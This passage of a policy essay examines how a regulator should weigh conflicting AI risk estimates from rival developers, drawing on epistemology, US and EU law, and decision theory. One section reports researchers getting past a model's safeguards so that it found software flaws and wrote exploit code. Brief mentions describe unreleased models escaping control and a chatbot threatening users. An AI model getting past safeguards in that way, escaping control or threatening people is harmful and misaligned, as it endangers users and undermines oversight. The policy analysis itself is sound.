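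In April 2026, a regulator that deferred to developers would have let Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview and let OpenAI release GPT-5.5, which is what happened. But if developer B tests developer A's model and puts the risk at 10% while A puts it at 1%, deferring to A would favour the company with a model to sell. Such disputes may become more common. Elon Musk, for example, has called for leading US and Chinese developers to test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). And if A and B disagree about a general technique, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, there is no maker to defer to.

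The regulator's own staff have no model to sell, and they can test A's and B's models with the same methods. Even if they are weaker judges than the developers, they can help break a tie, as the earlier calculation showed.

The argument for courts deferring to the regulator is mainly about who should decide. Judges know less about AI than the regulator or the companies do, and two judges who heard the same experts might rule differently. If a legislature gave the regulator the task of assessing these risks, it presumably wanted the regulator's judgement rather than a court's.

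### Authorities and advisers

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's judgement replaces a person's own reasons. Someone who accepts an authority still has their other evidence, but does not weigh it against what the authority tells them. Her example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, and does not count any hurry they are in as a reason to go on.

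Zagzebski's main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and concerns track records. Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an assessor answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and the authority will be right on 27 of those. An assessor that always follows the authority will be right 90% of the time. If it follows its own opinion in half of the disagreements, with no way of telling which half it should pick, its accuracy falls to 80%.

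She also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects this argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. She points out that a person could follow an authority every time by giving its opinion great weight, without setting any other evidence aside. Some policies are also better than following it every time, such as making an exception when one is certain that the authority is wrong. In the example above, the authority makes 10 errors in every 100 answers. An assessor that could recognise two of them with certainty would be right 92% of the time, but it would have to use its own evidence to recognise them.

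Zagzebski accepts that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can see that the prescription is absurd only by comparing it with other things they know, which, on Zagzebski's view, they should set aside.

The disagreement matters most when two authorities conflict. On Zagzebski's account, a regulator is justified in deferring to an authority if it judges that it is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out itself. If A and B both meet this condition, the regulator has equally good reasons to replace its own judgement with 1% and with 10%. It could not weigh the two figures against each other, because the theory excludes weighing. Lackey considers it entirely unclear what the theory would recommend in such a case.

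A defender of Zagzebski could say the regulator should choose an authority for each topic before it hears any answers. The regulator might rely on A for facts about how A trained its model, and on the regulator's own staff for how attackers behave. This would prevent contradictions but would not help on a topic where the regulator has no reason to prefer A to B.

Lackey would instead treat experts as advisers whose opinions are evidence, as jurors do when each side calls its own expert. Conflicting advice is then less of a problem, since it gives the regulator more material to weigh. She argues that even people who cannot tell which expert is more reliable can tell which one explains the issues more clearly or answers questions better. She is right, but the expert who explains better may still be wrong, and as Goldman warned, companies can coach their experts to sound convincing. A clear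 explanation helps a regulator mainly by showing which premises it needs to test.

Lackey also gives the example of Matilda, a cancer doctor who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She has not seen the scans and knows this only because a competent colleague told her. Lackey thinks Matilda should not simply assert the diagnosis, because she could not answer the patient's questions about it. Similarly, a regulator that announced a risk of 1% only because A had said so could not explain the figure when B asked about it.

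Her most practical objection is that someone who has relied entirely on an authority has had no reason to gather other evidence, and will have little to rely on after rejecting that authority. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, much of which the US Federal Aviation Administration delegated to Boeing, shows how this can happen to a regulator. After two crashes killed 346 people, an international review in 2019 concluded that the agency had not known enough about the flight-control software involved to assess Boeing's work on it independently. A regulator that leaves all testing to AI developers takes a similar risk, even if the developers have been right so far.

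Lackey accepts that a novice may have to rely on an expert almost completely, so a regulator that follows her view could still adopt A's conclusion on most technical points. But it would keep its own testers and records and use them when something looked wrong.

### How far AI law defers to developers

Several recent laws rely heavily on the developer's judgement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under this approach, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trust but Verify*, the state trusts companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. The paper defends this approach partly as a way to collect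 evidence before legislators write more detailed rules that might soon be out of date.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Two honest companies could therefore publish estimates of 1% and 10% for the same model without either breaking the law.

New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Illinois' SB 315 also requires large developers, from 2028, to hire a third party each year for an "independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements. These audits will show whether a company does what it promised, but companies can promise different things. Suppose A's framework allows release if a skilled attacker would need at least a week to defeat the safeguards, and B's requires at least a month. If a model's safeguards would last two weeks, A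 could release it and B could not, but both could pass their audits.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers (Article 91), evaluate models itself or through appointed experts (Article 92), and require corrective measures (Article 93).

| Law | Who assesses the risk | What B's warning about A's model could lead to |
|---|---|---|
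| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | The developer, under its own published framework | A penalty if A broke its framework or misled the public |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, under its own published framework | The same, and from 2028 an auditor may report that A did not comply |
| EU AI Act | The developer, usually following a voluntary Code of Practice | A demand for A's documents, an evaluation by the Commission, then restrictions on the model |

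None of these laws explains how to weigh two conflicting assessments, though the EU's comes closest. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. B's estimate of 10% would not be enough by itself, but it could give the Commission a reason to investigate. The Act does not specify how much weight B's estimate should have once the Commission has its own results.

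Even in the EU, the developer makes many of the choices that determine what an assessment will find. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the Code of Practice leaves developers to decide which of these choices are relevant and how to describe them. Her examples include OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model that sometimes refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability but more likely to report one that does not exist.

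The way a developer counts refusals can change its results substantially. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails at 50. A developer that counts refusals as failures would report a score of 20%, while one that follows OpenAI's rule and counts them as successes would report 50%. A regulator that deferred to both developers would unknowingly accept two different scoring rules.

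Martino Lena proposes that the EU AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices, and that each developer state what it decided at each and why. Regulators could then compare developers and challenge unusual choices. They would still have to decide for themselves which of two defensible choices to follow.

### Proposals to move the decision elsewhere

Leading developers have proposed to set common standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report in *The Information* that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release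 and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, whose own incentives are a separate problem. Nobody has yet explained what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

The plan is modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but the Trump administration could not agree on an executive order to provide it, and the companies now plan to go ahead without it.

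Such a body could prevent many conflicts by making A and B use the same tests and scoring rules. It would be a much less convincing judge of a dispute between them if both companies helped to run it, and a regulator that deferred to it would still be deferring to developers.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the July version of a US congressional bill under which developers would write and publish their own frameworks, subject to minimum federal requirements. Licensed private verifiers would then judge whether each framework was adequate. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because verifiers could adapt as the technology changes, whereas technical standards written into law would quickly become outdated. The bill would shift much of the deference from developers to verifiers. If developer A's verifier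 accepted a framework that developer B's verifier would have rejected, the government would again face conflicting assessments.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious federal proposals as of early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could order evaluations and block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest, by requiring the regulator's approval before any release of an advanced model. All three would give the regulator the final decision, but it would still need a way to choose between A's estimate of 1% and B's estimate of 10%.

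State and federal officials are also acting without Congress. The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report for California's governor that recommended independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdown orders. California would have to base an emergency order on the evidence available within hours or days, so it would probably have to rely heavily on its own staff.

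Some groups reject deference to developers altogether. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The groups argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

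### Whether developers act on outside findings

One test of whether developers deserve deference is how they respond when outsiders find a problem. This test applies to the dispute between A and B, since B is an outsider when it reports a danger in A's model.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the broadest study of the question. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about the most capable models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of the 211 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

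For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company documented publicly and linked explicitly to the finding. Governments did little more, as the researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

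A company that gave no such response may still have acted. It may have fixed the problem without saying so, announced the fix without mentioning who found the problem, or written privately to the outside evaluators. Some companies may have had good reasons for silence, because describing a new safeguard in detail can help attackers get past it. Others may have already replaced the model or found a mistake in the evaluators' tests.

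How much these possibilities matter depends on how often companies publicise the fixes they make. If every public response in the study reflects a real fix, then:

share of findings fixed = 14% ÷ share of fixes that companies publicly link to the finding

The study cannot show what share of the problems companies fixed, because the estimate depends on how often they publicly link a fix to the finding behind it. If they do so for half of their fixes, they fixed about 28% of the problems; if for a quarter, about 56%; and if for only one in seven, nearly all. A public response also does not show that a fix worked. For example, the UK institute could not verify OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

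The study shows that outsiders usually cannot confirm that a company has acted on a warning, not that developers judge risks badly or ignore most warnings. A regulator that defers to A after B has reported a danger would therefore be relying on a response it may never see.

The regulator could change this by requiring A to answer B's finding within a fixed period, in confidence if necessary. A's silence would then be much stronger evidence, because a company with a good answer would have good reason to give it. Casper and his colleagues recommend such formal procedures, with verification and follow-up, modeled on oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that companies should also have to fix the faults that outside testers find, since testers alone cannot change what companies do.

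### Whether the regulator's own experts deserve deference

Government experts can also be biased, or may lack experience. The head of an evaluation company told Axios, in *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, that on several occasions UK government specialists he was working with had suddenly left for jobs at OpenAI. That is one person's account, but frequent departures would weaken a regulator's expertise. Staff who hope to work for a developer might also hesitate to criticise it.

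Political pressure is a separate problem. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the US government's testing centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. This request does not show that anyone has altered a test result. But if A and B disagreed about a model that the White House wanted on the market, an outsider could no longer be sure that the centre's conclusion reflected only the evidence.

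A regulator can reduce this doubt by having its technical staff record their estimate and reasons before political leaders see them. If the leaders then choose differently, they can tell the public whether they accept a higher risk or disagree with the staff about the facts.

The best experts may also have no power to act. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to contribute expertise rather than impose requirements on developers. This may help it get access to models, but someone else would have to decide whether to keep a model off the market.

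### What US courts require

A company that loses such a dispute may sue, and US courts have clear rules for conflicts between experts. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), environmental groups wanted the US Army Corps of Engineers to reconsider the environmental effects of a dam. Two state biologists had written a memo predicting more harm to fish than the Corps expected, and a soil survey suggested the water would be muddier. The Corps concluded that neither document was significant enough to require a new study.

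The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Corps, holding that when specialists disagree, an agency "must have discretion to rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts", even if a court would have found the other side more persuasive. But it also said that judges must not defer automatically and must check that the agency has considered the new information and made a reasoned decision. Independent experts had also found serious faults in the biologists' memo, which helped the Corps.

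If a federal AI regulator examined both companies' evidence and its staff estimated the risk of A's model at 7%, a court would probably not replace that figure with A's 1%. The regulator's position would be weaker if it had no qualified experts of its own or had ignored a test that A submitted.

Courts defer most to agencies when the science is uncertain. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told licensing boards to assume nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no radiation into the environment once the site had been sealed. The commission had acknowledged that this was uncertain. The Court reasoned that courts must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science. Forecasts of how people will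 misuse a new AI model would very likely count as such predictions.

Such deference has limits. In the same month, the Supreme Court ruled in the *State Farm* case that a federal agency had acted unlawfully when it dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The agency had concluded that automatic belts would do little good, but had not properly considered requiring airbags alone. A regulator could make the same mistake if it allowed A's model because B's proposed ban seemed too strict, without considering a limited release.

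*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still consider the agency's view and must respect any discretion that the statute validly gives the agency. The Supreme Court also stated that review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices remains deferential.

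Suppose a statute let the regulator block any model that posed "an unreasonable risk". A court would generally defer to the regulator's estimate of 7%, because it is a factual finding. But the court would decide for itself whether "unreasonable risk" includes harm that a criminal causes with the model, because that is a question of law. A might accept the regulator's figure and argue that the statute does not cover that kind of harm. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by defining the harms in detail or by expressly letting the regulator set the limit.

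The Supreme Court confirmed the distinction in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court thought the board should have looked more closely at the effects of the extra oil drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges not to micromanage such choices if they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. The case concerned environmental studies, but the Court relied on *Baltimore Gas* and on general principles of administrative law that would also apply to a federal AI regulator. State courts reviewing decisions under California's or New York's AI laws would apply their own states' rules.

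An agency can lose this deference through political interference. In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), a federal judge in New York set aside the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to let 17-year-olds get an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The judge found that the agency had departed from its usual procedures and acted under political pressure. If the White House told the government's AI testers what to conclude, a company could use similar arguments against a decision based on their work.

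A court victory for the regulator is weak evidence that its estimate was right. If a court would uphold a well-explained estimate of 7% whether the true risk was 1% or 10%, its ruling adds no evidence about the model. A foreign regulator should not treat the ruling as a second opinion. There is also a danger that if the regulator accepts A's assessment without checking it and the court then defers to the regulator, A's judgement could decide the case without anyone else having examined it.

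### When a regulator departs from scientific advice

EU courts have dealt with the opposite case, where public authorities reject what their own scientific advisers tell them. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The Council feared that this use would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics used in human medicine. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the ban.

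In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that the committee's opinion did not bind the EU's institutions, partly because scientific experts lack the democratic responsibility that political decisions require. But an institution that departs from such an opinion must explain why, at a scientific level at least equal to the opinion's. The Council met this requirement by relying on parts of the committee's own analysis and on reports from other expert bodies.

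Under the judgment, a regulator can disagree with its experts but must have evidence for doing so. If the EU's scientific advisers sided with A and put the risk at 1%, the Commission could still restrict the model because of B's warning. It would have to explain, for example, that the advisers had tested the model too briefly and that B's longer tests had defeated the safeguards. Pointing out that B was more worried would not be enough.

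## The case for acting on the more worrying assessment

Regulators often have to act before they know who is right. The Council of the EU, for example, banned virginiamycin while scientists still disagreed about how dangerous it was. Similarly, a regulator who can't tell whether developer A or developer B has judged a model correctly may still have good reason to act as if B, the more worried of the two, is right.

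### When to delay a release

A simple rule compares two costs. The assessor should delay a release if:

probability of harm × cost of harm > cost of delay

Suppose serious harm would be a loss of 100 units and a delay would be a loss of 4. The delay would remove the risk completely, because the company would use the time to repair its safeguards. Delay is then better than release if the probability of serious harm is above 4 ÷ 100, or 4%. Release has an expected loss of 1 unit under A's estimate of 1%, which makes it better than delay, but 10 units under B's estimate of 10%, which makes it worse.

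An assessor who uses the linear pool gets 5.5% and delays, while one who uses the geometric pool gets 3.2% and releases. Both formulas treat A and B equally, so the decision depends on which formula the assessor uses.

Suppose the assessor thinks one developer is right but cannot tell which. If q is the chance that B is right, release has an expected loss of 1 + 9q units, which exceeds the 4 units lost by delaying once q passes one-third. An assessor who is 60% confident in A should therefore delay. This is the best argument for acting on the more worrying assessment, because it can hold even when the assessor thinks B is probably wrong.

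The result is just as sensitive to the size of the harm. If the harm were 20 units, the threshold would be 20%, and the assessor should release even by B's estimate. At 1,000 units, the threshold would be 0.4%, and the assessor should delay even by A's. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe, which it calls "hyperanxiety". To guard against this, an assessor should ask A and B how bad they think the harm would be as well as how likely it is.

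Delay may also remove only part of the risk. If it removed half, the threshold would rise to 8%, and an assessor with an estimate of 5.5% should release. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this problem for AI development as a whole. Across ten versions of the model, rules that moved computing power into safety research early reduced risk most consistently. Rules that delayed development late did so less consistently, though they helped under some conditions, such as when safety research became more productive as AI grew more capable. A delay to a single release likewise helps only if someone uses the time to make the model safer.

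### What it is worth to find out

The assessor can also calculate how much it should pay to learn who is right. Suppose it thinks A and B are equally likely to be right.

| | Expected cost of release | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | 1 | 4 | Release |
| B is right | 10 | 4 | Delay |
| The assessor cannot tell | 5.5 | 4 | Delay |

Without further evidence, the assessor delays, for a loss of 4. If it could first find out which assessment was right, it would release when A was right and delay when B was right, for an average loss of (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5. A decisive test is therefore worth up to 1.5 units.

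Real tests are less reliable. A test that identified the right developer 80% of the time would reduce the average loss to 3.4, so it would be worth 0.6. A test that was right less than two-thirds of the time would be worth nothing here, because the assessor should delay regardless of the result.

Testing also takes time, but the assessor can test while the model is on hold. Suppose the 4 units are the loss from an eight-week delay, at half a unit a week. If a decisive test showed after three weeks that A was right, the assessor could release the model five weeks early. Such a result would be useful until the end of the sixth week, when the loss from waiting two more weeks would equal the 1 unit of risk that A expects.

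### Maximin

The threshold rule requires a probability, and some people doubt that anyone has a usable one for AI catastrophes. One alternative is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Release could lead to a loss of 100 units, while delay leads to a loss of 4, so a regulator following maximin would delay. It would also delay if A and B both put the risk at one in a million, because maximin ignores probabilities.

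The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends maximin for AI. If a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can measure precisely, he thinks policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case rather than wait for better estimates. They already act on rough estimates of the risks from pandemics and climate change. Tokson was arguing for laws that set basic safety requirements, and using his argument to keep a particular model off the market goes further.

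The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more cautious in *‘We simply do not know’*. He starts from three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for maximin. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains it would give up, and face outcomes it could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy and added that the threat must be realistic. His example is a choice between two gambles. One either pays $100 or gets the chooser shot, and the other either pays $50 or brings a slap on the wrist.

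Few policy choices are so easy. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate very large gains in wealth, health and safety. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops were once standard examples for maximin, and he thinks both now look badly out of date. A society that spent heavily to prevent every hazard with an unknown chance of catastrophe might have nothing left to prevent one with a 90% chance of lesser but still severe damage. He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case and avoiding it means giving up relatively little.

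### Working with a range

If the assessor trusts A and B enough to believe that the truth lies between their estimates, it knows more than maximin assumes. The expected loss from release is then between 1 and 10 units. Sunstein suggests breakeven analysis for such cases. If the loss from delay were half a unit, the assessor should delay wherever the truth lay in that range, and if it were 12, the assessor should release. If it were 4, the right choice would depend on whether the expected loss from release was above or below 4.

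A cautious assessor might compare the largest loss under each option, 10 units for release and 4 for delay, and choose delay. But by this method it would also choose delay if the loss from delay were 9 units, which would save only 1 unit if B was right and waste 8 if A was right. It could instead minimise its largest possible regret, which is the difference between the loss from its choice and the loss from what would have been the best choice. It would then delay if the loss from delay were 4 units and release if it were 9, which seems more sensible.

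Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends asking experts for more than a single probability. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a person who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the person's "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, and at most four do, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. If the person had to give one probability, they might say 1/3, because a third of the sides they saw have stars. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much the person doesn't know about the die.

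In this scheme, an expert divides 100% between evidence that harm will occur, evidence that it will not, and ignorance. The expert's probability is the first share divided by the sum of the first two. A and B might have these shares:

| | Evidence for harm | Evidence against harm | Ignorance | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% | 1% |
| Developer B | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99% | 10% |

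A and B would then agree about the evidence of danger and disagree only about the evidence of safety. The assessor should spend its time checking why A thinks the model is safe.

Lohn describes two rules for combining the judgments of independent experts. Dempster's rule discards the cases in which the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts those cases as ignorance. If the assessor treats 1% and 10% as the shares of evidence for harm, it must then decide what the remaining 99% and 90% mean. It cannot work this out from the two figures alone, and a wrong guess can change the result enormously.

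| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief in harm | Plausibility of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 10.9% | 100% |
| Evidence against harm | Yager | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| Evidence against harm | Dempster | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With a 4% threshold, these results could support either release or delay. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and results is an important shortcoming. A Plausibility of 100% also means only that nobody has offered evidence against the harm, which is true of many new technologies. Lohn's practical advice is easier to follow. Besides the probability, the assessor should ask each developer how strong the evidence is for and against harm.

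### A veto for the most alarmed developer

If a regulator always acts on the highest risk estimate, any developer can stop a rival's release. Suppose each developer wrongly flags one safe model in ten, independently of the others. If two developers judged every model, at least one of them would flag 19% of safe models. With five developers, the figure would be 41%, and with ten, 65%. The regulator would block more safe models simply because more developers were judging them.

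Having more developers assess a model also makes it more likely that one of them notices a real danger. If each would catch 60% of dangerous models, and their misses were independent, two would catch 84%. An assessor can keep most of this benefit by investigating each alarm and delaying release only if a first check doesn't rule out the danger.

The rule is also easy to exploit. Rivals may have commercial reasons to exaggerate, and B could block A's model by reporting just over 4%. To pass the threshold, B would have to report more than 7% with the linear pool and nearly 15% with the geometric pool.

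AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government take a weighted average of risk estimates instead of allowing such a veto. Several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would require every company to stay below a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month. The forecasting group concedes that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could misuse such a subjective process to punish a company it disliked.

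### The suspension of Fable 5

Delay can also hurt people. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

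Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter had given no details of the security concern. It said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do what the report described. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 40 security specialists signed an open letter protesting that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

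The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company had tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming requests more often than before.

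Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but outsiders with access to the report could check its claim about other models. If the claim is right, the suspension removed very little risk, because attackers could have found the same flaws with other products. Similarly, suppose three-quarters of the harm B fears would happen anyway through models already on the market. Delay would then prevent only 2.5 of B's 10 units of expected harm, less than the 4 units lost by delaying, so the assessor should release even if B is right.

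On 12 June, officials could not rule out that the technique would unlock more dangerous abilities. But they could have given the same task to older models within days, which would have been an easy way to test whether withdrawing Fable 5 would protect anyone.

### Who has to prove what

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to basing any restrictions on speculative estimates. They regard estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI as guesses, because forecasters have no comparable past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from.

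Narayanan and Kapoor think track records cannot show which forecasters are better. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet with one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first score higher. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

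This is a good reason to give B's 10% estimate little weight if B has no tests to support it. But A's 1% may also be a guess, and one reader replied to the essay that uncertainty is a reason to doubt low estimates as well as high ones. A and B also disagree about the risk from one model over a fixed period, and test results and incident reports are far more informative about that than about the risk of human extinction.

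Demanding proof before acting can also prevent anyone from gathering it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that companies hold much of the evidence and may prefer not to publish it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023.

Casper and his colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering models, reporting incidents and paying for outside risk assessments. If such rules revealed whether A or B was right, they would be worth up to 1.5 units in the example above.

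The legal burden of proof can decide a case by itself. Suppose a court applies the usual standard, which requires one side to show that its claim is more likely than not, and the evidence leaves the judge 50% confident in B. The government loses if it has to show that the risk exceeds 4%, and A loses if it has to show that the risk is below 4%. This standard also fits the threshold rule badly, because an assessor that is 40% confident in B should delay but could not show that B is probably right.

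A bill that Anthropic drafted for the US Congress would require much more from the government. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A 10% chance of such harm over the next year might not count as imminent, so the government could lose even if the judge fully believed B. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates argued the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

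### Limited release and conditional approval

An assessor can often choose an option between full release and delay. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, access for approved users only, and hosted access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried that people might use the model for disinformation.

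According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he did not want this to become the long-term arrangement. He hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks after a small group of government-approved partners received it.

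Suppose a limited release would give up benefits worth 1 unit and remove 80% of the risk.

| | Full release | Limited release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | 1 | 1.2 | 4 |
| B is right | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Each is equally likely to be right | 5.5 | 2.1 | 4 |

A limited release is only slightly worse than a full one if A is right, and better than delay even if B is right, so the assessor can choose it without settling the dispute. However, delay would be better on average if a limited release removed less than about 45% of the risk.

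A limited release also produces evidence about what the model can do and how often its safeguards block legitimate work. A preview without incidents is only weak evidence about misuse, because the approved partners are not the criminals B worries about.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how those left out can appeal. It contrasts the EU's published legal powers with a US executive order of June 2026, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government should see first. A developer that cannot find out why its model is restricted cannot produce the evidence that would lift the restriction.

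An assessor can address this by approving a release conditionally and stating in advance what would change the decision. If B expects attackers to defeat A's safeguards within a month, the assessor could let A release the model but require it to report every successful attack and suspend access after a severe one. The two sides would first need to agree on what counts as severe. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its four criteria are how much new ability an attack on the safeguards provides, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could put it to real use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same.

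Such conditions work only if the company can withdraw the model. It can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the weights (the files needed to run the model). An assessor should therefore want stronger evidence of safety before it allows the weights to be published.

The regulator also has to be able to act quickly. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently later. They warn that overly strict rules could drive development to countries with less oversight. In the running example, a regulator that could respond fast enough to halve the expected harm of full release, from 5.5 units to 2.75, could reasonably allow a release that a slower regulator should delay.

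## Whether an assessor with no stake must revise its view differently

A regulator that approves a model conditionally has to keep revising its estimate of the risk as new reports arrive. Developers A and B have to do the same, but each starts from its own conclusion and has a financial or reputational stake in it. Most philosophical advice about disagreement is for people in the developers' position. An assessor with no such stake in either conclusion may need different advice.

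The rules for revising a belief are presumably the same for everyone. A stake gives a developer a reason to want its model to be safe, but no reason to believe that it is. An assessor with no stake might still revise its view differently, because it starts from a different view and often has different evidence.

### A worked example

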